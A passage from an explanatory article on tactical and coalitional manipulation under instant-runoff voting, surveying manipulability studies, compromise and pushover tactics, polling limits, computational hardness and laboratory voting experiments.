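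Survey answers have an advantage over ballots because respondents gain nothing by lying about whom they like. But the contests include politicians who never stood against one another, and the rating someone gives a president in an interview may not match the ranking they would give after a campaign.

### Film ratings and real ballots

Durand tested IRV on two large collections of rankings, one from Netflix users and the other from American elections.

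| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles (complete sets of rankings) | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Original sets behind them | 2,243 | 162 |
| Condorcet winner exists | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| IRV not open to manipulation | 95.87% | 96.30% |

In the Netflix profiles, the candidates are films, which users had rated from one to five stars. Each profile covers three to eleven films, all rated by the same group of at least 1,000 users. Users often gave two films the same number of stars, so Durand broke ties by adding a small random amount to each rating. He did this five times for each original set, which produced 11,215 profiles.

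The FairVote profiles come from ballots in 162 American ranked-choice elections with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. Many ballots were incomplete, and Durand filled in the missing places at random. He repeated this 62 times per election.

Because of these repetitions, the figure of 96.30 per cent rests on only 162 elections. The 3.7 per cent that were open to manipulation are equivalent to six of them, and three more such elections would raise the rate above 5 per cent.

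Filling in blanks at random also changes voters' apparent preferences. Someone who listed only one candidate may have had no opinion about the others, but the completed ballot ranks them all. If that voter's favourite loses, the voter could then be counted in a coalition for another candidate. The completed ballots also split evenly between any two candidates their voters left out, which pulls those pairwise contests towards a tie. Both effects can create opportunities for manipulation that did not exist in the real electorate.

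Another bias has the opposite effect. Durand had to treat the FairVote ballots as sincere, although some voters may already have compromised. If supporters of a losing candidate had helped a centrist win by ranking the centrist first, the ballots would show a popular centrist winning, and the election would look safe from manipulation. The Netflix ratings do not have this problem, since users who wanted good recommendations had reason to rate honestly. But films do not campaign against each other, and people who love one film have little reason to dislike the others, so the ratings may show more agreement than a divided electorate would.

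Both collections show that the conditions for a tactical vote rarely existed, though not whether anybody attempted one, and older evidence agrees. De Panafieu and colleagues cite several studies in which IRV was among the rules most resistant to coalitions. One of these, a 1984 study by Chamberlin, Cohen and Coombs, used rankings from five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association. That is a small sample, but the voters were choosing between real candidates for a real office. Green-Armytage reports that in 2006 Nicolaus Tideman found IRV the least manipulable of seven rules, using data from 87 elections.

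### Comparing IRV with the other rules

*Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) extended the perturbed culture thresholds to all the standard voting rules that use rankings. A rule with a lower threshold needs less agreement among voters to protect the result from manipulation.

| Rule | How it chooses | Threshold, 4 candidates | Threshold, 10 candidates |
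|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | Eliminates the lowest first-preference score | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds | Top two advance | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| Minimax | Lightest worst defeat | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | Eliminates the lowest Borda score | 18.2% | 22.9% |
| Plurality | Most first preferences | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Black | Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda winner | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Borda count | Most points | 40.0% | 72.7% |
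| Veto | Fewest last places | 100% | 100% |

Minimax's threshold is 1/7 for three or more candidates because the rule is open to burying. Supporters of X can rank W below Y even though they prefer W. Then only voters who sincerely prefer W to both X and Y still rank W above Y, and their share is θ + (1 − θ)/3. If that is smaller than the (1 − θ)/2 who prefer X to W, W's false defeat by Y is worse than X's real defeat by W. The two shares are equal at θ = 1/7. Several other Condorcet rules, including the Schulze method, have the same threshold.

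Durand then checked these predictions against the Netflix and FairVote collections. Rules with the same threshold had almost the same manipulability rates, and with five candidates the order of the thresholds closely matched the order of the rates in both collections. IRV's manipulability rate stayed below 12 per cent on the Netflix data for every number of candidates from three to eleven. The model predicts that the two-round system becomes more vulnerable than minimax once there are more than nine candidates, and in the Netflix data this happened at seven or eight.

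The model predicts less accurately for rules that depend on the lower places on the ballot. Coombs, which eliminates the candidate with the most last places, was more open to manipulation than its threshold implied, while veto was less open than predicted when there were few candidates. Durand traces the errors to the common ranking, which favours one candidate at the top of the ballot but singles out only one at the bottom. The comparison leaves out approval voting and other rules that use ratings, so the evidence for those comes from the earlier simulations.

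Resistance to coalitions is only one reason to choose a voting rule. Durand notes that someone may prefer a rule with a property that IRV lacks, such as monotonicity. Under minimax, ranking a candidate higher never hurts that candidate, but coalitions can manipulate the result more often than under IRV.

### Why the advantage shrinks on a left–right line

*New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems on random populations. IRV and its variants were generally the most resistant to manipulation, but this "seems to fail when the culture is single-peaked", meaning that voters' preferences fit a left–right line.

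Green-Armytage's spatial model shows how much difference this makes. The rates below are for 99 voters.

| Issues | IRV, 3 candidates | Minimax, 3 candidates | IRV, 5 candidates | Minimax, 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1% | 15.3% | 58.5% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 18.7% | 29.7% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 19.8% | 11.8% | 40.9% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 19.2% | 4.5% | 35.6% |

With one issue, IRV and minimax are about equally vulnerable to manipulation. IRV is still less vulnerable than plurality, whose rates are 28.2 per cent with three candidates and 72.7 per cent with five. As the number of issues grows, IRV's rate falls sharply, while minimax's stays about the same with three candidates and falls more slowly with five.

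The centre squeeze, in which candidates on both sides take first preferences from the one between them, opens elections to manipulation. Suppose A, C and B stand on a line in that order. Everyone closer to A than to C is also closer to A than to B, so if A beats C one to one, A has more than half the first preferences and is safe from manipulation. The same is true of B. If neither A nor B has a majority, C is the Condorcet winner, but C is certain to be safe only with more than a third of first preferences. When A and B stand fairly close to C, the squeeze leaves C with less than a third, and the election is usually open either to a compromise vote that saves C from elimination or to a pushover vote that eliminates C.

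With more issues, a candidate in the centre is no longer caught between two others in this way. Measure positions from the centre of the electorate, with the voter at *v* and the candidate at *c*. On one issue the squared distance between them is *v*² − 2*vc* + *c*². Since *v*² is the same for every candidate, the voter ranks the candidates by

*vc* − *c*²/2.

The first term measures agreement between the voter and the candidate. The second is a penalty for candidates far from the centre, and it is the same for all voters. On a single issue, a middle candidate's agreement term always falls between those of the two rivals, so one rival or the other always has a higher one. The middle candidate can be a voter's first choice only by having a smaller penalty.

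With many issues, the agreement term becomes a sum over all of them, and a voter's agreement with one candidate is only weakly related to their agreement with another. The candidate nearest the centre then has an initial advantage with every voter, whichever rivals remain. This advantage protects the candidate much as a common ranking protects W in the perturbed culture.

How much this exception matters depends on how closely real politics fits a single line. Green-Armytage and colleagues regard the one-dimensional model as unrealistic for elections between people, because it implies that only the two outermost candidates are ever ranked last, whereas real voters also rank others last. In their comparison, the two surveys and the eight-issue spatial model gave similar manipulability rates, while the one-dimensional model and the impartial culture model were outliers.

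That is a good reason to prefer the lower rates as a general guide, but the rate can still be high when the electorate does not fit a line perfectly. With two issues and five candidates, IRV was open to manipulation in 30 per cent of the simulated elections. Contests with several serious candidates and one dominant left–right divide are likely to be open to manipulation more often than the 4 per cent average for the FairVote ballots suggests.

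## What a coalition must know and coordinate

Real groups do not know every other ballot, unlike the coalitions assumed in calculating manipulability rates. They have opinion polls, leaflets and volunteers, and they cannot check how anyone votes. Compromise voting works much better than pushover voting under these conditions, although the two can look identical on the ballot paper.

### The same switch with two purposes

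With three candidates, compromise and pushover are open only to voters whose favourite would lose the last round under sincere voting. In both tactics, some of these voters rank the third-placed candidate first. In a compromise, that candidate overtakes the voters' favourite and beats the sincere winner in the last round. In a pushover, that candidate overtakes the sincere winner, and the voters' favourite stays in the count and wins the last round.

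The table compares the two 100-voter examples from the earlier sections.

| | Compromise example | Pushover example |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere first preferences | A 40, B 35, C 25 | A 41, C 31, B 28 |
| Sincere winner | A | C |
| Who switches | B's supporters, to C | A's supporters, to B |
| Who must drop out first | B, the switchers' favourite | C, the sincere winner |
| Switchers needed | 6 or more | 4 to 9 |
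| Last round that must go right | C against A | A against B, with the switchers' ballots counting for B |
| Share who must comply if the campaign asks every supporter | more than 14% | between 7% and 24% |

Each compromise vote narrows the gap it is meant to close by two votes, while a pushover vote narrows its gap by only one because it takes nothing from the sincere winner. Carrasco and colleagues point out that this makes a compromise vote twice as powerful.

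The last row matters most to a campaign. B's campaign can make the same request of all 35 of its supporters, and the result is the same whether 15 per cent or all of them agree. If A's campaign asks all its supporters, it has to guess how many will agree.

A's campaign could limit how many supporters vote tactically by asking only those born in November or December. They make up about a sixth of the 41, or nearly seven voters, which would not be too many even if all of them agreed. But more than 44 per cent of them would have to agree to rank a rival first, and the campaign would have to stop its other supporters from copying them.

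### What a poll can tell a campaign

A full forecast of a three-candidate count needs nine numbers: each candidate's score when all three stand, and both scores in each of the three pairwise contests. Four candidates require 28 numbers, and five require 75. A poll of first choices gives only the scores with every candidate standing, which is three, four or five of these numbers. For both tactics, the earlier examples included pairs of elections with identical first preferences where the same switch worked in one election and backfired in the other.

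Few published polls report full rankings. Most ask for a first choice, and some add a second. Australian pollsters often estimate the result between the two main parties by assuming that preferences will flow as they did at the last election. This covers only one pairwise contest and leaves out the others, which a tactical campaign needs.

Sampling error is a further problem. Suppose a poll of 500 people finds exactly the figures in the pushover example. C leads B by 3 points and A leads C by 10, so the pushover window runs from 3 to 10 per cent of the electorate. By the standard formula, the 95 per cent margin of error is 6.7 points on the first lead and 7.4 on the second. If the campaign moves 6.5 per cent of the electorate, the middle of the window, it will miss the true window more than one time in four. With 1,000 respondents, it will miss about one time in seven.

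Those figures assume a perfectly random sample and exactly the right number of switchers. Real polls also go wrong because some kinds of people don't answer, some who say they will vote stay at home, and others change their minds. An error of three points on one candidate's share is common, and would be as large as C's whole lead over B.

The same 500 interviews would be much more useful to B's campaign in the compromise example. C leads A by 20 points in a pairwise contest, with a margin of error of 8.6, so the campaign can be confident that C would beat A. The main danger is that B would have won without any tactics. A leads B by 6 points in the last round, but there is about a one in eleven chance that B is really ahead and the poll missed it through sampling error.

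Voters who are unsure how others will vote can still have reason to vote tactically. Carrasco and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by McLennan that, under several kinds of such uncertainty, every voting rule except dictatorship has situations in which a voter does better on average by misreporting their preferences.

They found most of the opportunities for tactical voting in the round with three candidates left, and they advise voters to ignore every other round. To benefit from changing an earlier elimination, a group has to predict who would remain in each later round, with and without the change.

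### Margins that hide a close elimination

Past results can also mislead a campaign about how close an election was. The usual measure is the last-round margin, which is half the difference between the final two candidates' vote totals, rounded up. *Election Manipulation 100* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague) compares it with the true margin, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner.

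Their example has 136 ballots: 55 list only X, 30 list Z and then X, 36 list Y and then Z, and 15 list only Z. Y drops out first, and Z beats X by 81 to 55. The last-round margin is 13, the number of ballots that would have to change from Z to X to tie that round. But Z led Y by only 45 to 36 in the first round. If five of the voters who listed Z and then X had listed Y and then Z instead, Y would have had 41 votes and Z 40. Z would have dropped out and X would have beaten Y by 80 to 41, so the true margin is five.

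This doesn't mean that five tactical voters could have changed the result, because the five ballots belong to people who prefer Z to X, and changing them elects X. Blom and colleagues consider someone who tampers with the electronic records and can therefore alter any ballot. The voters who want X to win are the 55 who listed only X. They would need a pushover in which more than nine but fewer than ten of them rank Y first. No whole number fits, so they can succeed only if a tie-break goes their way. The true margin is therefore a minimum for the size of a coalition, and the number needed can be much larger.

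Calculating the true margin takes some work. Blom and colleagues start with each possible new winner and build elimination orders backwards, one candidate at a time. For each partial order, they calculate a lower limit on the number of ballots that would have to change, and they drop the order once that limit reaches the smallest number already known to change the winner.

The true margin of an instant-runoff election is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. In 88 of the 93 seats at the 2015 New South Wales state election, it equalled the last-round margin, which is about half the gap between the final two candidates. The proportional difference was largest in Lismore, where the last-round margin was 1,173 but changing 209 of the 47,046 ballots would have been enough to change the winner. The Australian Electoral Commission, which runs federal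 elections, recounts automatically when the final two candidates are fewer than 100 votes apart. That rule would not have triggered a recount in Lismore, where they were more than 2,300 votes apart.

When the two margins are equal, moving votes from the winner to the runner-up is usually the way to change the result with the fewest changed ballots. Tactical voters cannot do this, because the ballots of everyone who ranks the runner-up above the winner already count for the runner-up in the last round.

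### How large a group has to be

The square-root rule for groups of fixed size comes from *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia 2022). When voters pick rankings at random, the chance that *B* of *n* voters can change the result in their favor is roughly proportional to *B*/√*n*, until *B* reaches about √*n*. The rule applies to IRV and most other familiar voting methods.

The square root arises because, when voters choose at random, the typical gap between two candidates grows with the square root of the number of voters. With three candidates and 10,000 such voters, the gap in first preferences is typically about 82 votes. Ten compromise voters can overturn a lead of fewer than 20 votes, and the chance that a given candidate leads another by that little is about 10 per cent. With a million voters, the typical gap is about 816 votes and the chance falls to about 1 per cent. The group would need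 100 members instead of ten to bring it back to 10 per cent.

The theorem gives the rate at which the chance shrinks but not the chance itself, because the multiplier is unknown and may be very large when there are many candidates. It was still a big improvement, because the best previous lower limit for a single voter under IRV shrank in proportion to 1/*n*⁶⁷. Durand notes that the result cannot be used to compare voting rules, since the same formula applies to so many of them.

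In an election with *n* voters, a group's chance of changing the result goes from low to high at around √*n* members. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (2012) shows that the chance rises gradually as the group grows from a small multiple of √*n* to a large one. Walsh's *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found the same in simulations, where a group of about √*n* people casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time.

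Random rankings produce far more near-ties than real electorates do, so the √*n* figure, only 1,000 for a million voters, makes manipulation look easier than it is. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* instead assumes that every set of totals for the possible rankings is equally likely, which produces fewer close elections. Under that assumption, the chance that *k* voters can manipulate the result is at most a constant times *k*/*n*, so a hundred times as many voters cuts a group's chance to about a hundredth. To keep the same chance in a larger electorate, a group has to remain a fixed share of it. Xia's own results imply that a small group's chance shrinks exponentially when voters' preferences are far from a tie.

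The New South Wales seats are closer to Slinko's assumption. Each had roughly 47,000 ballots, which makes √*n* about 220. Only four of the 93 seats had a true margin that small, and in three of those it was also the last-round margin. In most seats, thousands of ballots would have had to change to produce a different winner.

### Whether the right ballots are hard to find

Even a group that knew every ballot would have to work out what to submit, and under IRV this can be a hard computing problem. *Single transferable vote resists strategic voting* (Bartholdi and Orlin, 1991) considers one voter who knows all the other ballots and wants a particular candidate to win. It proves that deciding whether any ranking would achieve this is NP-complete. Running the count is a quick way to check a suggested ranking, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size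 of the problem. But a quick method that always found a successful ranking when one existed would also solve a huge family of other problems for which nobody has such a method.

On his research page *Voting and social choice*, Bartholdi contrasts this with plurality and the Borda count, where an individual can work out a tactical vote without such difficulty. Some researchers hoped that the difficulty would protect elections in practice by keeping voters from finding tactical ballots, even though the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out complete protection in principle.

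That protection is weak in ordinary elections because it depends on having many candidates. With three candidates, there are only six full rankings, and a voter can try them all. Coleman and Teague (2007) showed in *On The Complexity of Manipulating Elections* that the problem is hard only if the numbers of voters and candidates can both grow without limit. For *m* candidates and *n* voters, their method for coalitions takes time roughly proportional to *m*!·*n*, where *m*! is the number of orders in which the candidates could drop out. De Panafieu and colleagues describe it as still the best exact method in 2026.

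The table applies that formula to 50,000 voters, supposing that a computer does a billion steps a second.

| Candidates | Possible orders | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 0.006 seconds |
| 8 | 40,320 | 2 seconds |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 3 minutes |
| 15 | 1.3 trillion | 2 years |
| 20 | 2.4 quintillion | 3.9 million years |

The New South Wales seats had between five and eight candidates, so a laptop could have done the calculation for any of them in seconds. The hardness result still holds with as few as three candidates if some votes carry more weight than others, as at a shareholders' meeting, but ballots in a public election all count the same.

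NP-completeness also describes only the worst cases, and Walsh tested whether typical ones are hard. His program searches for a single voter's best ballot without fixing the whole ranking in advance. It runs the count and checks in each round who is about to drop out and whether one extra vote would save that candidate. If it would, the program tries both saving the candidate and letting them drop out. A vote used to save a candidate stays with that candidate until they drop out, and then the voter can choose again.

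With 128 candidates and 128 other voters choosing at random, this took an average of about three minutes on a desktop computer of the time, compared with nearly two hours for an earlier method. Walsh also tested voters with correlated rankings and samples from real rankings, including those of ten teams of scientists who had ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA Mariner spacecraft and those of a university hiring committee. Almost all of the millions of elections he tested were easy to solve. The harder cases had many voters and many candidates, and in those a single vote hardly ever changed the result.

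Walsh's experiments covered one voter or a group casting identical ballots. His earlier paper, *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009), left open whether the problem is hard in practice for a coalition whose members may cast different ballots, as a pushover requires. Coleman and Teague had tested a simple shortcut and found that it would usually fail. With few candidates, their exact method makes a shortcut unnecessary.

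Carrasco and colleagues consider the complexity result largely irrelevant to large elections for another reason. One vote is very unlikely to decide any given elimination, so the chance that it decides two in the same count is negligible. A voter therefore only has to consider ballots that change one round, which is a much simpler problem.

The calculation is therefore a small obstacle for a campaign with a computer, though laboratory evidence cited by de Panafieu and colleagues suggests that the effort of working out a tactic may still put off ordinary voters. A campaign's difficulty is that all these programs treat the other ballots as known and fixed.

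### Learning to vote tactically from partial information

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit measured how much a tactical voter loses by not knowing the other ballots. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks, each playing one voter in a committee of 5 to 21 people choosing among three to six candidates. Each network received its voter's rating of each candidate and one kind of partial information about the other voters, then produced a ranking to submit. The study covered eight voting rules and six kinds of information, including each candidate's first-preference score, the winner of each pairwise contest, and the candidate who would win if everybody voted sincerely.

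The researchers scored each network by how much its voter gained on average over voting sincerely, as a share of the difference between the voter's best and worst candidates. They compared this score with the gain of an ideal voter who knew every ballot.

The ideal voter could gain more under IRV than under some of the other rules, but the networks, with only partial information, gained little. Under the Borda count, the networks did well even when they knew only who would beat whom. IRV therefore resists tactical voting partly because a voter needs a lot of information to benefit from it.

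First-preference scores, which most polls report, were of little use. They helped somewhat against several rules with three candidates, but with six they were enough for a profitable tactic only under plurality and perhaps, barely, Borda. Knowing who would win each pairwise contest was more useful. In two of the study's three models of voters' preferences, large enough networks could use this to gain at least something under all eight rules. Adding the size of each majority made little difference except under Borda and Black's rule, which can fall back on Borda.

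As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal voter's gains grew, but the networks captured a smaller share of them.

The least manipulable rules were minimax and Split Cycle, which both elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Networks that knew only the name of the sincere winner achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal gain under IRV, but gained almost nothing or lost under minimax and Split Cycle. In the results for coalitions, by contrast, IRV resisted manipulation much better than minimax.

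The two kinds of study measure different things. One voter can change the result only when the count is almost tied, and the tie-breaking method significantly affected the IRV results with three candidates and an even number of voters. Holliday and colleagues did not study coalitions or elections in which everybody votes tactically, leaving both to later work. Their findings on first-preference scores are more useful for a large election, because they agree with the examples in which identical polls led to opposite advice.

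### When opponents respond

A plan that needs thousands of recruits is hard to hide from opponents. Their options for countering it differ sharply between the two tactics.

In the compromise example, suppose that six of B's supporters have ranked C first, so that A has 40 votes, C has 31 and B has 29. A's supporters can respond only with a pushover, ranking B first themselves to keep B in the count, and this has all the usual difficulties. If two of them do so, B ties with C, and A wins if the tie-break eliminates C. If three do, C is eliminated, but A and B then tie at 50 each in the last round. If four do, B, the last choice of all 40 of A's supporters, wins by 51 to 49. With a seventh compromise voter, A could not win even with a lucky tie-break.

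The reverse is true in the pushover example. Suppose seven of the A>C>B voters rank B first, so that B has 35 votes, A has 34 and C has 31. C would drop out and A would win, which is the worst result for the 22 voters who rank B>C>A. If just three of those 22 rank C first, A and C have 34 votes each and B has 32. B drops out and C beats A by 53 to 47, the same count as under sincere voting.

This response is an ordinary compromise, so C's campaign can ask for it openly. All 22 can do it safely, and they lose nothing if the rumoured pushover never happens, because C would have won anyway. A pushover plan therefore has to stay secret until voting ends. In an electorate of a million, it would also need more than 30,000 recruits.

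When every voter votes tactically, the result need not be the one a majority would choose. In *Some Properties of Hare Voting with Strategic Voters*, Ordeshook and Zeng found that when everyone votes tactically under the single transferable vote, in districts that elect several members, Condorcet winners are not guaranteed to be elected.

### Secret ballots and signed rankings

The secret ballot makes a plan harder to enforce, because a campaign that asks a sixth of its supporters to switch cannot find out how many did or correct the number before the count.

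A campaign can, however, check its recruits' votes to some extent if there are many candidates and officials publish every ballot. Teague, Ramchen and Naish, in *Coercion-Resistant tallying for STV voting*, describe how someone who wants to control a vote can demand a particular ranking and then look for it among the counted ballots. If there are eight candidates and the plan is to rank B first and A second, the other six can be ranked in 720 ways. A campaign could give each of 720 recruits a different order and check afterwards which orders appeared. Other voters might choose some of the same orders by chance, but they would rarely choose the unusual ones.

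To prevent coercion and bribery, Teague and colleagues proposed a way to count encrypted ballots that lets outsiders verify the result without seeing the rankings. This would also take away a coalition's only means of checking how its members voted. Even without encrypted counting, a coalition could check only after the election, too late to correct a pushover attempt that had gone wrong.

### What parties do instead

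Parties have cruder methods that need less information and discipline. In Australia, party volunteers stand outside polling places and hand out how-to-vote cards, which show a recommended ranking of the candidates. The card usually puts the party's own candidate first, so its advice on the other places matters only if that candidate drops out. It can supply the transfers that a compromise relies on, but it cannot save a squeezed centrist from elimination, as a compromise vote can. In the compromise example, once six of B's supporters have switched and B has dropped out, C trails A by 31 votes to 40. C therefore needs at least ten more of B's 29 remaining ballots than A gets, and a card from B's party that ranks C second could produce that margin.

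In a ranking pact, two candidates each ask their supporters to rank the other second. C's 25 supporters in the same example split 13 to 12 in favour of A. If C's endorsement persuades four of the 13 to put B second, B wins the last round by 51 to 49 without anyone abandoning a favourite. But if those four voters really preferred A, they have helped to elect their last choice. The pact does nothing for C, who drops out as before.

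A candidate's withdrawal achieves everything that a compromise vote does. If B leaves the race, all 35 of B's supporters count for C, who beats A by 60 to 40. Only the candidate has to decide, so nobody needs to persuade thousands of voters or submit a false ranking. But the candidate needs to know the same things as a compromise voter, and a mistaken withdrawal backfires in the same way. Candidates usually have to decide before officials print the ballots, so they rely on older and less reliable polls than voters have on election day.

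A campaign can also try to get the effect of a pushover without asking its own supporters to switch, by helping a weak rival win over the strong rival's voters. In the pushover example, suppose that advertising persuades two of C's supporters who ranked B second to rank B first. C then has 29 votes to B's 30 and drops out, and A beats B by 60 to 40. A keeps all 41 of its first preferences, so it doesn't risk dropping out early. The danger is that the advertising also wins over voters who preferred A to B, each of whom cuts A's lead in the last round by two votes.

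## What a single voter can gain, and how well voters choose

Most voters never join a coalition. Each fills in one ballot and decides alone, perhaps after seeing a poll or two, whether to rank the candidates sincerely.

### The expected benefit of one ballot

The expected benefit of voting tactically instead of sincerely is the chance that doing so changes the result, multiplied by how much the voter values the change. If it could change the result in several ways, the expected benefit is the sum of these products, with changes for the worse counted as negative.

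In the compromise example, A had 40 of the 100 first preferences, B 35 and C 25. Suppose a supporter of B values a win for B at 10 points, a win for C at 6 and a win for A at 0. Once either B or C has dropped out, the ballots B>C>A and C>B>A count for the same candidate. If A is sure to reach the last round, the choice between them matters only when it decides whether B or C drops out.

Suppose also that C is sure to beat A. If B would lose to A, ranking C first replaces A with C, a gain of 6 points. If B would beat A, it replaces B with C, a loss of 4. Let *p* be the chance that the ballot decides which of the two drops out, and *q* the chance that B would lose to A. The expected benefit is

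*p* × [6*q* − 4(1 − *q*)].

The tactic is worth trying only if *q* is above 40 per cent. The poll of 500 people described earlier left about a one in eleven chance that B was really ahead of A, so *q* is about 10/11 and the bracket comes to 5.1 points. If *p* is one in 10,000, the expected benefit is about 0.0005 points on a ten-point scale. In a larger electorate *p* is smaller, which shrinks the benefit, but the benefit becomes a loss only if the voter's information about the last round puts *q* below 40 per cent.

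### Two ways one ballot can change the winner

Under plurality voting, one ballot matters only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. Under IRV, it can also matter by changing which candidate is eliminated in an earlier round. Baltz (2025), in *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote*, calls a ballot directly pivotal if a candidate wins because the voter ranked that candidate, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate makes a different candidate win.

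Baltz illustrates both with the four candidates from Alaska's 2022 election for Congress and an invented set of 240,000 ballots.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich | Bye | Palin | Peltola |
| 60,000 | Palin | Peltola | Begich | Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola | Bye | Begich | Palin |

Bye loses every tie-break and Palin wins every one. The result then depends on what one further voter does.

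| The further voter | Drops out first | Drops out second | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at home | Bye | Begich | Palin and Peltola tie at 120,000, and Palin wins |
| ranks Peltola first | Bye | Begich | Peltola beats Palin by 120,001 to 120,000 |
| ranks Bye, Begich, Palin | Begich | Palin | Peltola beats Bye by 180,000 to 60,001 |
| ranks Palin first | Bye | Begich | Palin beats Peltola by 120,001 to 120,000 |

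One extra voter can elect Peltola either by ranking Peltola first or by ranking Bye, Begich and Palin and leaving Peltola off the ballot. In the second case, the extra vote saves Bye, so Begich drops out and Begich's ballots pass to Bye, instead of Bye's passing to Begich. Bye then has 60,001 votes to Palin's 60,000, so Palin drops out and all 60,000 of Palin's ballots pass to Peltola, who wins.

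If this voter likes Peltola least, the sincere ballot produces the worst possible result. So does ranking Begich first, because Begich would then overtake Palin. The voter's best ballot is a compromise vote that ranks Palin, their third choice, first. Staying at home would also elect Palin here, but the voter could know this only by predicting two ties exactly.

To find the chance of a direct effect, Baltz considers every order in which the other candidates could drop out. For each order, the calculation multiplies three things:

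- the chance that the candidates drop out in that order;
- the chance that the last round is tied, or that the voter's candidate is one vote behind;
- one half, because a fair tie-break would elect the right candidate half the time without the extra vote in a tie, and half the time with it when the candidate is one behind.

The expected benefit from direct effects, compared with staying at home, is the result multiplied by the difference in value between the two finalists, summed over all the orders. For indirect effects, Baltz looks for near-ties for last place and works out who would win after each possible change in the order. There are 24 complete orders with four candidates and 120 with five.

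The method works for any number of candidates and needs only the rankings that the voter expects others to cast. To keep the equations manageable, Baltz treats the comparisons of vote totals as independent, although under IRV the totals in one round largely determine those in the next. The formula for direct effects also counts near-ties only in the last round. As written, it therefore seems to miss cases where a ballot saves a centrist from early elimination and the centrist then wins comfortably, which is how a compromise vote works.

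Baltz compared IRV and plurality in simulated electorates of 1,000 voters. In one set, support was spread evenly among the candidates. In the other, half the voters shared one ranking and the rest chose at random. The chances of casting a decisive ballot were similar under both systems, and Baltz suggests that they may therefore offer similar tactical opportunities. The simulations don't go far enough to support this, because a decisive ballot need not be a tactical one. The reported chances are also totals across all possible ballots. With three candidates, IRV allows six full rankings and plurality only three choices, so equal totals mean a lower average chance for each IRV ballot.

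### Why the gain is smaller under IRV

Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, used the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys to measure the benefit of voting tactically instead of sincerely. For each person, they calculated which ballot had the highest expected benefit under plurality and under IRV, and how much better it was than a sincere ballot.

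They repeated the calculation while varying how precisely the voter could predict the result and how many of the other voters were voting tactically. This is closer to a real voter's position than manipulability rates, which are calculated as if the voter had perfect knowledge and everyone else voted sincerely.

When voters could predict the result fairly well and few others voted tactically, the average gain from tactical voting was about five times as large under plurality as under IRV. The gap widened when voters could predict the result less well and more of the others voted tactically. The main conclusions also held when Eggers and Nowacki allowed the voting system to affect people's preferences or the number of parties standing.

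With precise predictions and sincere opponents, the proportion of voters who would do better by voting tactically was higher on average under IRV than under plurality, and much higher for some sets of preferences. The average gain was still smaller under IRV because each of these voters gained less. As an invented example, if 40 per cent of voters could gain 5 points each under plurality, the average gain across all voters would be 2 points. If 50 per cent could gain 0.8 points each under IRV, the average would be 0.4 points, a fifth as much.

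This is compatible with the similar chances of being decisive that Baltz reports. Suppose that 100 people have voted. X and Y have 45 first preferences each, and Z has 10. Five of Z's voters put X second and five put Y second. One more voter likes Z best, then X, then Y.

Under plurality, a sincere vote for Z leaves X and Y tied, while a vote for X elects X. Under IRV, the voter can rank Z first and X second. Z is eliminated with 11 votes, the voter's ballot passes to X, and X beats Y by 51 to 50. One ballot can decide the election under both systems, but only plurality requires the voter to abandon a favourite.

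A tactical voter also needs to know more under IRV than under plurality. Under plurality, a supporter of a hopeless candidate loses nothing by switching to one of the two leaders, so the voter needs to know only which two are ahead. The IRV voter in the compromise example could gain 6 points or lose 4, depending on how the last round would turn out. If the voter's estimate of *q* falls from 90 per cent to 50, the value of the bracket falls from 5 points to 1.

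Under IRV, other people's tactical votes further reduce a voter's opportunity to gain from voting tactically. Once six of B's supporters have ranked C first, C is two votes ahead of B, and every further switch adds two to the lead, so one more ballot is less and less likely to decide who is eliminated. Under plurality, by contrast, each supporter who leaves a minor candidate makes that candidate less likely to win and gives the remaining supporters a better reason to leave too. This is why Eggers and Nowacki find many opportunities under IRV for a well-informed voter when everyone else votes sincerely, but most of them disappear when the voter is less informed or others also vote tactically.

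### When voters can see every other ballot

The calculations so far show what an ideal voter would gain, but not whether people can find the right ballot. Dellis and Kröger (2024) tested this in laboratories in Montreal and Quebec City for their working paper, *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting?*

After passing a test on how the count worked, each of the 104 participants voted in a group with three computerised voters. Before voting, the participant saw how the other three would rank every candidate. The participant earned $40 if candidate A won, $30 for B, $20 for C and, in elections with four candidates, $10 for D. Participants voted in six elections, three with three candidates and three with four. They voted in each election twice in a row under IRV and twice in a row under the Borda count, which awards points by rank. The researchers then drew one of the 24 votes at random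 and paid what it had earned.

Two of the six elections show what participants had to work out. In both, one computerised voter ranked B first and two ranked C first, so if the participant voted sincerely, A got one vote, B one and C two. The only important difference was the second choice of the voter who ranked B first.

| | B's voter ranks C second | B's voter ranks A second |
|---|---|---|
| Computerised ballots | B>C>A, C>A>B, C>B>A | B>A>C, C>A>B, C>A>B |
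| Average earnings from A>B>C (sincere) | $22.50 | $27.50 |
| Average earnings from B>A>C (top two swapped) | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| Participants who swapped under IRV | 39.4% | 35.6% |
| Participants who swapped under Borda | 51.9% | 9.6% |

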